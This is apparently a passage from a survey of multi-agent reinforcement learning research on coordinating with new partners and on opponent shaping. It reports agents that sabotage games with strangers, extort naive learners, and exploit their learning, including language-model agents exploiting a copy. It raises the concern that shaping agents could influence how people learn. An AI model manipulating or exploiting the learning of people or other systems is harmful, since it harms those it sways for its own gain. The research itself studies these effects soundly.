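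Without the third term, agents learn to keep the cross-play score low by sabotaging games with partners that aren't copies of themselves. A cook might start each game by leaving a plate in an odd place. If the partner picks it up, the cook treats the partner as a copy and the two cook normally. If not, the cook stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. Two conventions may look completely incompatible even though they are identical after the handshake. No human partner would play that way.

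CoMeDi uses mixed play to discourage agents from sabotaging games with strangers. For a random number of steps at the start of an episode, it mixes actions from self-play and cross-play. The rest of the episode is self-play, and *M*(π, π′) includes only the rewards from this part. An agent that sees an untouched plate can no longer conclude that its partner is a stranger, because the plate may have been left by mixed play and sabotage would then lower the agent's own score in the self-play that follows.

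Sarkar and colleagues tested this with two players on a line of five spaces. Both players must move at every step. They score when they land on the same space, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scored 1.37 with a script that favoured the right and 0.38 with one that favoured the left. A useful second convention would do the reverse. The table shows CoMeDi's results for four values of β.

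| β | Self-play | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With left-leaning script | With right-leaning script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 1.13 | −0.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 1.23 | 0.16 |

With no mixed play, the agent sometimes stepped off the line to spoil the game. With β = 0.5, it cooperated perfectly with itself and complemented the first convention. With β = 1, it followed exactly the same path as the first convention in 24 per cent of their games together, so too much mixed play reduces diversity.

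In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on a CoMeDi pool, 2.48 with one from a pool without mixed play, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. An expert human partner averaged 3.25. The CoMeDi agent was trained to imitate all eight conventions while also doing well in self-play, rather than as a best response to the pool. Sarkar and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 people played most like the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and only five played most like any of the other seven. Nobody followed a single convention throughout.

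### Many kitchens instead of many partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) introduces Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which uses no partner pool. CEC trains one agent by self-play in a new kitchen every episode. A generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, dispensers, serving areas and players at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Training excludes the five original kitchens.

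A simpler game suggests why this might work. Two players on a grid score when they stand on two different green squares. If the squares are always in the same places, a pair can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", and each player can then fail with a partner who learned the opposite. If the squares and players start somewhere new each time, that rule rarely helps. Changing the layout probably works much like the relabelling in other-play, by making conventions tied to particular places unreliable.

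CEC agents from different runs scored 0.93 out of 1 with each other in the fixed version, which they had never seen. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored about 0.96. FCP agents coped with new partners in the version they had trained on, but failed when the squares moved. CEC also needs memory, and never achieved a positive score without a recurrent network.

In Overcooked's five original kitchens, CEC had a higher average cross-play score than FCP and other methods trained in those kitchens. In 100 kitchens that were new to every agent, the methods trained on a single kitchen scored zero. Training the CEC agent further in one kitchen improved its cross-play there but worsened it in others.

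CEC agents could score well in cross-play with one another because they share a habit, such as always circling clockwise, that persists across layouts. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and the CEC agents still did well. They then had 80 people play with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with CEC scored higher than teams with FCP but lower than teams with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. People nevertheless rated the CEC agents as the best partners. These agents collided with people least often, and Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of the way may have reduced the number of soups they delivered.

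Kang and colleagues found weaker results for CEC. In their cross-play tests, it averaged 52 in Counter Circuit and 81 in Forced Coordination, compared with 107 and 140 for FCP. The two methods were about level in Coordination Ring and Cramped Room. Kang and colleagues trained FCP for 30 million steps, whereas Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion, so the FCP agents in the two papers may have been quite different. It is therefore unsettled whether training in varied kitchens works better than training with varied partners when the test kitchen is familiar, though CEC has a clear advantage in unfamiliar kitchens.

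### Many kitchens and many partners

Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's partly random partner to CEC. The average cross-play score in the five original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The combined method learned much more slowly, and they suspected it needed larger networks and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made the combination work with a pool of frozen partners. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains CEC agents from different seeds. It keeps an early, middle and late copy of each, as in FCP, so six runs give 18 partners. A cooperator then trains with a random partner in a random kitchen each episode. The objectives compare as follows, where *J*(π, ρ; *k*) is the return in kitchen *k* and *K* is the distribution of generated kitchens.

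| Method | Objective | What varies in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | *J*(π, π; *k*) | Nothing |
| FCP | E[*J*(π, ρ; *k*)], ρ ~ *D* | Partner |
| CEC | E[*J*(π, π; *k*)], *k* ~ *K* | Kitchen |
| CECP | E[*J*(π, ρ; *k*)], ρ ~ *D*, *k* ~ *K* | Partner and kitchen |

Only FCP and CECP use an other-play reward. CEC still trains by self-play, and Zhang and colleagues found a task where this hurts cooperation with new partners. Two agents forage on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stay on the same one. Varying the goal locations does not determine which one the agents should choose, so each training run can develop its own rule, such as always taking the upper goal. CEC agents handled new goal locations well with their training partners, but their scores dropped with partners from other runs. With both new partners and new locations, they earned about half as much as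 CECP agents. Self-play and FCP failed whenever the locations were new.

CECP also trains the cooperator to predict what the game will look like at the next step. The recurrent network condenses the history into a set of numbers *z*. From *z* and the cooperator's own action *a*, a second network predicts the next state *s′*. The prediction loss is

*L* = E[−log *p*(*s′* | *z*, *a*)]

and training maximises the CECP objective minus λ*L*, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so a good prediction requires *z* to contain information about the partner. This is an auxiliary loss like the one in MATE, and adds nothing to the agent's reward. Without it, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

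Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from *z* whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. The classifier did better than chance and improved as the episode went on. They found no such information in the memory of a CEC agent, which had never trained with partners of different skill. The cooperator also acted on what it had inferred. In one Coordination Ring situation, a pot needed one onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the cooperator put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to add the last one. With a poor partner, it walked to the other pot and made sure that at least one soup started cooking. But *z* captured general skill rather than each partner's particular intentions.

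Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each pool acted in the same states, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. The CECP pool averaged 0.30, close to FCP's 0.31 and below CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP still had higher cross-play scores in the five original kitchens than cooperators trained on the other two pools, even though only those cooperators had trained in these kitchens. It also beat CEC in 100 new kitchens. The measure counts a different route to the same pot as a difference, which is the weakness that Sarkar and colleagues identified. Even so, the result suggests that variety in actions poorly predicts how useful a pool will be.

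In the human study, 73 people each played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, once with each of six kinds of agent. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with FCP, CoMeDi, CEC or two other pool-based methods. People also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens a year earlier, so it does not show whether CECP or E3T works better with people. CECP also takes more compute to train than CEC, because each partner in the pool needs a full training run and the cooperator needs another.

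## Learning-aware agents in mixed groups

The players in Overcooked share one reward, and the partners in the training pools have fixed policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has its own reward, and independent learners usually end up defecting. A learning-aware agent can avoid this because its training covers a period in which the co-player's policy changes. But a learning-aware agent trained only with naive learners learns to exploit them, and a group of only learning-aware agents still ends up defecting. Meulemans and colleagues found that a mixed group of naive learners and learning-aware agents learns to cooperate.

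### Looking one update ahead

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, has the agent anticipate the co-player's next update. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the policy parameters of the agent and the co-player, and *J*₁ and *J*₂ their returns. A naive co-player takes a small step that raises its own return:

Δθ₂ = η ∂*J*₂/∂θ₂

where η is its step size. A naive agent would try to raise *J*₁(θ₁, θ₂), but a LOLA agent tries to raise *J*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player has updated. For small steps, it follows the gradient

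∂*J*₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂*J*₁/∂θ₂)(∂²*J*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The term before the plus sign is the gradient a naive learner would follow. The term after it is LOLA's correction, which multiplies the effect of the agent's policy on the co-player's update by the value of that update to the agent.

For example, suppose the agent cooperates with probability *k* after the co-player cooperates and always defects after the co-player defects. The co-player cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the agent earns 2*q* − *kq* per round and the co-player earns 2*kq* − *q*. The agent starts by always defecting, so *k* = 0, with *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.25. The ordinary gradient for *k* is −0.5, so a naive agent would keep defecting. The correction is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, because the co-player's gain from cooperating rises by 2 per unit of *k*,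 and the agent's payoff rises by 2 per unit of *q*. The total is +0.5, so the LOLA agent starts to return cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs each 2 lower than those in the payoff table used so far. The results below add 2 back, so mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0.

| Reward per round | With a naive learner | With a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
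| **LOLA agent** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Whatever the co-player uses, an agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning. Most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

However, LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the co-player's policy from its actions. They used the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is the other player's colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies.

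A later method, Advantage Alignment, replaces LOLA's second derivatives with estimates of how valuable actions are to the co-player. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model agents trained this way cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, but defected against a constant defector. The experiments paired learned agents only when they had the same seed number, so they did not test cooperation between agents trained with different seeds.

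### Looking many updates ahead

M-FOS, the method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trains an agent over the whole meta-game described earlier, in which each episode is one step. A meta-policy observes both players' latest policies and chooses the policy the agent will use in the next episode. It learns by trial and error which choices lead to higher reward in the long run, so it needs no derivatives of the co-player's learning rule.

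On the same scale as the table above, M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round with a naive learner, more than both players would get from mutual cooperation. The learner averaged −0.14, less than it would have got from mutual defection. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then kept switching between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner changed its policy in small steps, so it kept cooperating for a while after cooperation had stopped benefiting it. A version of M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm also exploited LOLA, averaging 1.27 to LOLA's −0.09, but a version trained with reinforcement learning settled on mutual cooperation with LOLA.

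Two M-FOS agents that train together are still independent learners, but in a larger game, so they can easily end up defecting. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The final agents played something close to tit-for-tat and averaged 0.99 with each other. This schedule already used both kinds of co-player, but mostly one after the other.

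*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS into a method called Shaper. A single recurrent network chooses the actions, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next. Memory within an episode lets the agent reciprocate, while memory across episodes lets it follow how the co-player is learning. When the experimenters stopped the co-player's learning after two episodes in one test, Shaper changed its play to exploit the frozen policy, but a version without memory across episodes did not.

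Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the network's weights and adjust the weights towards the changes that score well. This avoids having to work out which individual actions influenced the co-player, but makes little use of the information in each game.

### Giving each action the right credit

COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) uses the policy gradient, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, to train a long-memory policy like Shaper's. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) designed it to play with naive learners that play a batch of *B* games in parallel and make one update based on all of them. The agent's actions in one game can therefore affect the co-player's later behaviour in all *B* games, but only slightly.

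The batched meta-game works as follows:

1. The agent and the naive learner play *B* parallel episodes of *T* rounds each.
2. The learner updates its policy from the whole batch.
3. A new batch begins. The agent keeps its memory of all earlier episodes in the same row of games.
4. After *M* batches, the meta-game ends and the agent updates its own weights.

The agent maximises its total reward over all *MT* rounds, averaged over the *B* rows. A policy gradient makes each action more or less likely depending on its credit, the reward that the method counts as its consequence. The COALA-PG gradient is

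E[Σ*_b* Σ*ₗ* ∇log π(*aₗᵇ* | *hₗᵇ*) × *Cₗᵇ*]

Here *aₗᵇ* is the action at step *l* in row *b*, and *hₗᵇ* is the history of that row so far. ∇log π is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The credit *Cₗᵇ* is

(1/*B*) × (reward in row *b* during the rest of this episode)

\+ (1/*B*) × (reward in all *B* rows during all later episodes)

The current-episode part includes only row *b*, because an action cannot affect the other games until the learner updates. The later-episode part includes every row, because the update changes the learner's policy in all of them. The formula sums the *B* rows instead of averaging them. Each action has only about 1/*B* of the influence on an update, so averaging would make the learning signal vanish for large batches.

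The M-FOS rule leaves out the factor 1/*B* for the current episode. Suppose that cooperating once lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now but makes the learner's update more cooperative, and that the agent would gain 2 later if the learner used only that game. With a batch of 16, the update changes by only a sixteenth as much, so the agent gains 0.125 in each of the 16 rows. The total gain is still 2, so cooperating is worth it.

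| Rule | Credit from this episode | Credit from later episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1 / 16 = −0.0625 | (16 × 0.125) / 16 = 0.125 | +0.0625 |
| M-FOS | −1 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

COALA-PG makes the act more likely, but the M-FOS rule makes it less likely, and the error grows with the batch size. A simpler rule that follows each row separately has the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS rule from its public code because the M-FOS paper does not explain how to handle batches. This criticism does not apply to the earlier M-FOS results in the prisoner's dilemma, since Lu and colleagues calculated each episode's return exactly.

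### How learning-aware agents extort naive learners

To study why learning awareness leads to cooperation, Meulemans and colleagues used a small version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could calculate returns exactly. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Their first finding is that agents trained against naive learners learn extortion, even if they start as constant defectors. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012. With the payoffs used here, the extorter cooperates with these probabilities:

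| Previous round | General formula | χ = 1, φ = 1/3 | χ = 2, φ = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1 − φ(1 + 2χ) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | φ(χ + 2) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

χ is the ratio of the extorter's earnings to its co-player's, and φ controls how strongly the extorter reacts. When χ is 1, the strategy can be tit-for-tat, and when χ is 2, it can be the stingy tit-for-tat described earlier, which returns cooperation four times in five.

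The co-player cannot change this ratio, so its best reply is to always cooperate and accept the smaller share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that an extorter can steer any co-player that adapts to maximise its own return, even though the extorter's strategy depends only on the last round.

Over 64 random seeds, the policies that agents learned against naive learners fitted Press and Dyson's formulas much better than random policies did. Meulemans and colleagues did not expect an exact match, because their agents maximise reward over all of the co-player's learning, including the early episodes before it cooperates.

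### What happens when two extorters meet

The second finding is that two extorters become cooperative when they train against each other. An extorter profits from a naive learner because the learner changes its policy between episodes. A learning-aware opponent keeps its weights fixed throughout the meta-game, so in this small version there is no update to exploit. The best the agent can do is learn a good reply, which against an extorter means cooperating more.

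Suppose that both players cooperate in the first round. After that, the agent returns cooperation with probability *k* and its co-player with probability *k′*, and neither cooperates after a defection. The agent's discounted return is

*J* = (1 + 2γ*k′* − γ*k*) / (1 − γ²*kk′*)

Let γ be 0.95. If both players return cooperation with probability 0.8, each earns 4.17. If only the agent raises its probability to 1, it earns 5.65. Its co-player has the same reason to raise its probability, and once both probabilities reach 1, each player earns 20.

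This works only if the players are already fairly cooperative. The formula shows that raising *k* increases the agent's reward only when γ*k′* is above one half, which here means a *k′* above about 0.53. Otherwise, lowering *k* increases its reward, and the two players move to mutual defection.

### Why the group needs both kinds of co-player

The third finding is that when groups trained together from the start, those with both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but those with only learning-aware agents kept defecting. The policies in this experiment cannot remember earlier episodes, so playing several episodes with another learning-aware agent is the same as repeating one episode. The agent's gradient is then the same as a naive learner's, so a group with only learning-aware agents behaves just like a group of naive learners.

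In the appendix, Meulemans and colleagues give the gradient for a mixed group as a weighted average:

*p*_naive × ∇(return over many episodes with naive learners)

\+ (1 − *p*_naive) × ∇(return from an episode with the other learning-aware agent)

The return with naive learners is a co-player shaping return, and the return with the other learning-aware agent is an other-play reward in the broad sense. The paper's main text calls both of them shaping objectives.

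The simple policies with a single probability *k* show how the co-player shaping return and the other-play reward work together. For the shaping return, we use the naive learner from the earlier example, which starts at *q* = 0.5 and learns over five episodes. For the other-play reward, we assume that both learning-aware agents currently have the same *k*.

| Current *k* | Effect of the co-player shaping return | Effect of the other-play reward |
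|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises *k* | Keeps *k* at 0 |
| 0.4 | Raises *k* | Lowers *k* |
| 0.6 | Raises *k* | Raises *k* |
| 0.75 | None | Raises *k* |
| 0.9 | Lowers *k* | Raises *k* |

Training on the co-player shaping return alone takes *k* to 0.75, which is extortion, while training on the other-play reward alone leaves two constant defectors still defecting. When an agent trains on both, the naive learners give it an incentive to start returning cooperation. Once *k* has passed 0.53, the other learning-aware agent gives it an incentive to become fully cooperative. The other-play reward must have enough weight to overcome the pull back towards extortion.

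Similarly, when both learning-aware agents started the experiment as constant defectors, the mixed gradient at first changed only their probability of cooperating after the co-player alone had cooperated. They learned this response quickly because it rewards naive learners for cooperating. They took longer to start cooperating in the first round, since the naive learners gave them no reason to, and then shifted abruptly to full cooperation with each other. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium in the mixed group.

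Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium there either. Agents that started with it moved to slightly different policies that made naive learners become cooperative faster, but the agents still cooperated fully with each other. A policy with five probabilities can do this because, unlike the simple policies with a single *k*, it can treat a steady cooperator differently from a player who has only just begun to cooperate.

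Meulemans and colleagues conclude that naive, short-sighted learners are essential for cooperation among far-sighted ones. Weis and colleagues later achieved cooperation without separate naive learners by using agents that adapt within an episode.

In this game, the other learning-aware agent can be a copy of the same policy. Meulemans and colleagues report, without showing the data, that extorters also became cooperative when they played with copies of themselves. A self-play return can therefore serve the same purpose as an other-play reward here. This may not hold in games with many conventions, where copies agree too easily.

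Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a similar mixture of co-players that includes self-play. They train a network to act as the agent's learning rule, which adjusts the agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own experience. In the first stage of training, 40 per cent of the co-players are copies that use the same rule, 40 per cent are naive learners, and the rest nearly always choose the same action. The resulting rule had the highest average score in tournaments across five games against established shaping methods. However, each copy in self-play received credit for the average of both players' returns, so cooperation between copies doesn't show that self-interest was enough, whereas it was enough in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues.

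### Testing the explanation with LOLA

If this explanation is right, it should also account for why LOLA agents cooperate even though they train without separate naive learners. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that takes a few learning steps from the co-player's current policy. This gives the agent an incentive to shape the co-player's learning. After only a step or two, the modelled learner still plays much like the real co-player, so the agent is in effect also practising against another learning-aware agent.

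With more imagined steps, the imagined learner moves further from the real co-player, and the agent loses that practice. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 over 64 seeds. LOLA agents cooperated when the number was small, but their rewards fell as it grew.

Low rewards could also mean that the agents had learned to defect. To check this, the experimenters froze a policy trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner. The frozen policy extorted the learner into unequal cooperation. The two LOLA agents had therefore scored badly because each was trying to extort the other.

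The experimenters then added the ordinary gradient from playing with the real co-player, which is the gradient of the other-play reward. This improved results for agents that looked many steps ahead. The added gradient had no weight for agents that looked 1 or 2 steps ahead, 25 per cent for 3 steps, 40 per cent for 10 and 60 per cent for 20. Longer look-aheads needed more weight, as the explanation predicts, though the paper does not say how the experimenters chose these values.

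### Networks that work out whom they face

Exact gradients are available only in very small games, so Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with recurrent networks and sampled games. Each meta-game had 20 episodes of ten rounds, and naive learners updated from batches of 16. Four learning-aware agents trained together. They played against a naive learner in 75 per cent of their meta-games and another learning-aware agent in the rest, and had to work out from the history of play which kind of co-player they had.

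In mixed groups, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. When the experimenters removed the naive learners, the learning-aware agents failed to cooperate, as in the small version. In a separate experiment with only naive co-players, COALA-PG agents first shaped the learners into cooperating and then exploited them towards the end of the meta-game.

Cooperation depended on the choice of gradient. The same networks learned to defect when trained with the M-FOS rule or with the rule that follows each row separately. LOLA produced cooperation but required access to the co-player's parameters. When one agent trained with COALA-PG and the other with the M-FOS rule, both earned about 0.85 per round, so a single COALA-PG agent was enough to move the other away from defection.

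These results came from five seeds, and, as in the small version, the agents that cooperated had trained in the same group.

### Cleaning a shared river

The prisoner's dilemma has an action called "cooperate", but in most settings an agent has to learn what cooperation consists of. Meulemans and colleagues tested this in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a 20-cell grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. A player earns 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and stop growing at three or more patches of dirt. The game starts with three patches, so one of the players has to clean the river before either can pick apples.

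Cleaning brings no direct reward, so each player would prefer the other to do it. Players can also zap each other. A zap works nine times in ten at close range and freezes the other player for five steps.

Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners shaped the learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the agents did. These agents earned more than those trained with the M-FOS rule or the separate-row rule. The naive learners also earned more with them than with agents trained by the other two rules, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew.

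In a mixed group, the COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly, zapped less and earned higher rewards with each other than agents trained with the other rules. Because a naive learner that starts from scratch would need too many episodes to become competent at this game, each naive learner in the group started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents and then learned naively for up to five episodes. LOLA's imagined learner similarly starts from the other agent's current policy.

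### What shaping does to the naive learners

Naive learners in a mixed group are there to train the learning-aware agents. After each meta-game, the program discards what the naive learners have learned, so their losses matter little. Such losses would matter if a trained agent met people, or other people's systems, and could influence how they learn.

Shaping sometimes leaves naive learners better off than they would be playing only with each other, and sometimes worse off. The scores in the table come from different games, so they can be compared only within a row.

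| Method and game | Shaping agent | Naive learner | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.01 each |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | 1.49 | −0.14 | 0.02 each |
| Shaper, Coin Game | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Shaper, prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

A fixed extortion strategy can't push a co-player that replies optimally below the reward for mutual defection, because that co-player could always defect. M-FOS did more harm to a learning co-player because it changed its strategy faster than the co-player could respond.

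In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet, and the coins they hold determine how they play. Early on, Shaper collected almost all the coins, especially the "defect" coins. The learner was left with "cooperate" coins and learned to use them, which benefited both players. In the original Coin Game, by contrast, Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could take every coin before a beginner reached it, and so scored well by preventing its co-player from learning.

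A shaping agent that does well against naive learners may not do well with other shaping agents. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper and M-FOS agents separately against naive learners in the grid game and then paired them. Two Shaper agents earned about 16.5 each, and two M-FOS agents about 16.3. When a Shaper agent was paired with an M-FOS agent, the Shaper agent earned only 7.3 and the M-FOS agent 5.1. This is the familiar drop in score when agents are paired with partners that trained differently, here in a game with conflicting interests.

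Language models can also exploit naive learners by shaping what they learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, one copy of a 2-billion-parameter model learned to exploit another in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The exploiting copy influenced the other only through its moves, and its prompt contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

### Shaping in larger groups

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 2 for every other player who cooperates and 1 for defecting. The group's total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shaping agents. When there were more, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.

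The best number of shaping agents depended on the game. In Snowdrift, a single player can clear the road for everyone, and adding shaping agents raised the total reward because they were better at getting a naive learner to clear it. In a stag hunt, which succeeds only if enough players join in, adding shaping agents did not help. A single shaping agent's advantage over naive learning also shrank as the number of players grew, presumably because each player has less influence on the others.

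The figure of one third describes how many shaping agents play in the same game, whereas *p*_naive is how often a learning-aware agent meets a naive co-player in a two-player game, so one third is not a recommended value for *p*_naive. The training also differed, because Souly and colleagues trained each team of shaping agents as a unit and scored it on rewards earned in games with naive learners. Its members therefore never had to cooperate with shaping agents from another team.

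## In-context learners in a mixed pool

In the 2024 experiments with mixed groups, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate because the groups also contained naive learners, whose weights changed between episodes. Weis and colleagues replaced the naive learners with randomly generated fixed policies. Their agents adapt to a co-player within a single game, and other agents can influence how they adapt.

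### Playing without knowing the co-player

The experiment uses the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before, in games of 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy defined by five probabilities of cooperating, as in the small 2024 experiments. The program draws these probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The agent can infer which kind of co-player it has only from the history of the game.

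Random fixed policies seldom reward cooperation. Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability *p* after the agent cooperates and *q* after it defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(*p* − *q*), so it is worthwhile only if *p* − *q* is above one half. With random *p* and *q*, this happens one time in eight. The policies in the experiment also react to their own last move, so the exact fraction differs, but the agent should still defect against most of them and identify the exceptions from their responses.

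### Two learning algorithms

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, with 128 hidden units, in two ways. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. One output of the network, the actor, gives the probability of each action. Another, the critic, estimates *V*, the return the agent can expect from the current point. In its simplest form, the method scores each action by its advantage:

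*A* = *r* + γ*V*(next history) − *V*(current history)

If the action led to a better result than the critic predicted, *A* is positive and the action becomes more likely. The formula has no term for the co-player's learning.

The second method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. It trains a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next in the record of a game. The record contains the agent's actions, its rewards and what it observes of the co-player, so the model can predict both players' behaviour. To choose an action, the agent adjusts the model's predicted probabilities:

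π(*a* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *h*) × exp(β*Q*(*h*, *a*))

Here *h* is the history so far and *p*(*a* | *h*) is the model's probability that the agent takes action *a*. The model estimates *Q*(*h*, *a*), the expected return after that action, by simulating the next 15 rounds. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls the size of the adjustment.

For example, suppose the model gives cooperation and defection equal probability, and the simulations predict a return of 12 after cooperating and 2 after defecting. The odds of cooperating rise by a factor of exp(0.01 × 10), or about 1.11, so its probability rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The formula gives the policy that maximises

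E[*Q*(*h*, *a*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ *p*)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from the model's predictions. A small β makes large departures costly. The simulations are only reliable near the behaviour that the model has learned to predict, which is a reason to change the policy gradually.

Training starts with 200,000 games between random fixed policies and continues for 30 phases. In each phase, the agents play 20,000 games with the adjusted probabilities, and a newly initialised model then trains on all the games so far. The new model learns to predict the improved behaviour, so the next adjustment starts from that behaviour. If defection usually provokes retaliation in the recorded games, the simulations will include retaliation, which lowers the *Q* of defection.

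### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Both A2C and PPI agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents in the mixed pool. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages, mainly with PPI.

Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random fixed policies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it started each game without knowing which one it faced and soon settled on the best response. They call this an in-context best response. The agent had learned to do within a game what a naive learner does by updating its weights between games.

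Next, they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Extortion can work here because a simple extorter, such as the stingy tit-for-tat described earlier, is a fixed policy, and an agent that has learned the best reply to every fixed policy has learned to give in to it. Stingy tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.8 after its co-player cooperates and with probability 0 after its co-player defects. These probabilities differ by more than one half, so the best reply is to cooperate.

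Finally, they trained two of the extorters against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more as the game went on. The weight updates then reinforced this change, and the pair moved towards full cooperation.

The same stages were less reliable with A2C. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen co-player, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter. With these payoffs, a player can earn 1.25 only if the other earns no more than 0.5. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had found a better way to exploit its co-player or had a co-player that was easier to exploit. When two A2C extorters trained together, they at first became more cooperative, but with some random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. This test used five seeds, compared with ten for PPI.

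Learning agents in the complete mixed pool showed similar behaviour early in training. They tried to extort each other at the start of a game and became more cooperative later. They mostly defected against fixed policies that did not reciprocate.

In the 2024 mixed groups, the co-player shaping return and the other-play reward each came from games with a different kind of co-player. Here, games between two learning agents can provide both, because the co-player is a learned policy that also adapts during the game.

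### Why the fixed policies matter

Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection.

In one version of the experiment, the agents were told who they were playing. Before a game with a fixed policy, the agent received that policy's exact probabilities of cooperating. Before a game with another learning agent, it received a row of zeros. The pool stayed the same. Both learning agents did worse with this information. It lets an agent choose the right reply to a fixed policy without testing how its co-player responds. The agent can also treat games with learning agents as a separate task, in which it doesn't need to learn to adapt. As a result, neither learning agent can probably influence the other within a game, and both probably drift towards defection as ordinary independent learners do.

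In the other version, the pool had no fixed policies, so each agent trained only with another learning agent. For PPI, random sequences of actions also replaced the games used in pretraining, so the PPI experiment alone cannot separate the effect of the pool from the effect of pretraining. A2C has no such pretraining, and its agents also defected, which is stronger evidence that the pool matters.

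Training only with a learned partner led to defection, and adding fixed policies led to cooperation. The fixed policies helped because they differed from one another and the agent could not tell in advance which one it faced. With a single fixed policy, the agent would have had less need to infer what its partner was doing, since one reply would always have worked.

In Overcooked, agents trained with partner pools also learn to adapt, but both players share the reward for adapting well. In the prisoner's dilemma, adaptation alone makes an agent easy to extort. Adaptation leads to cooperation only when the co-player can be influenced in the same way.

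### Limits of the mixed-pool result

The evidence comes from one small game with two actions, and the main experiment used ten random seeds and no human partners. Weis and colleagues report results only for an equal split between learning agents and fixed policies, so the proportions needed for cooperation are unknown. They also tuned the A2C training settings separately for each stage, and those settings may not suit another game.

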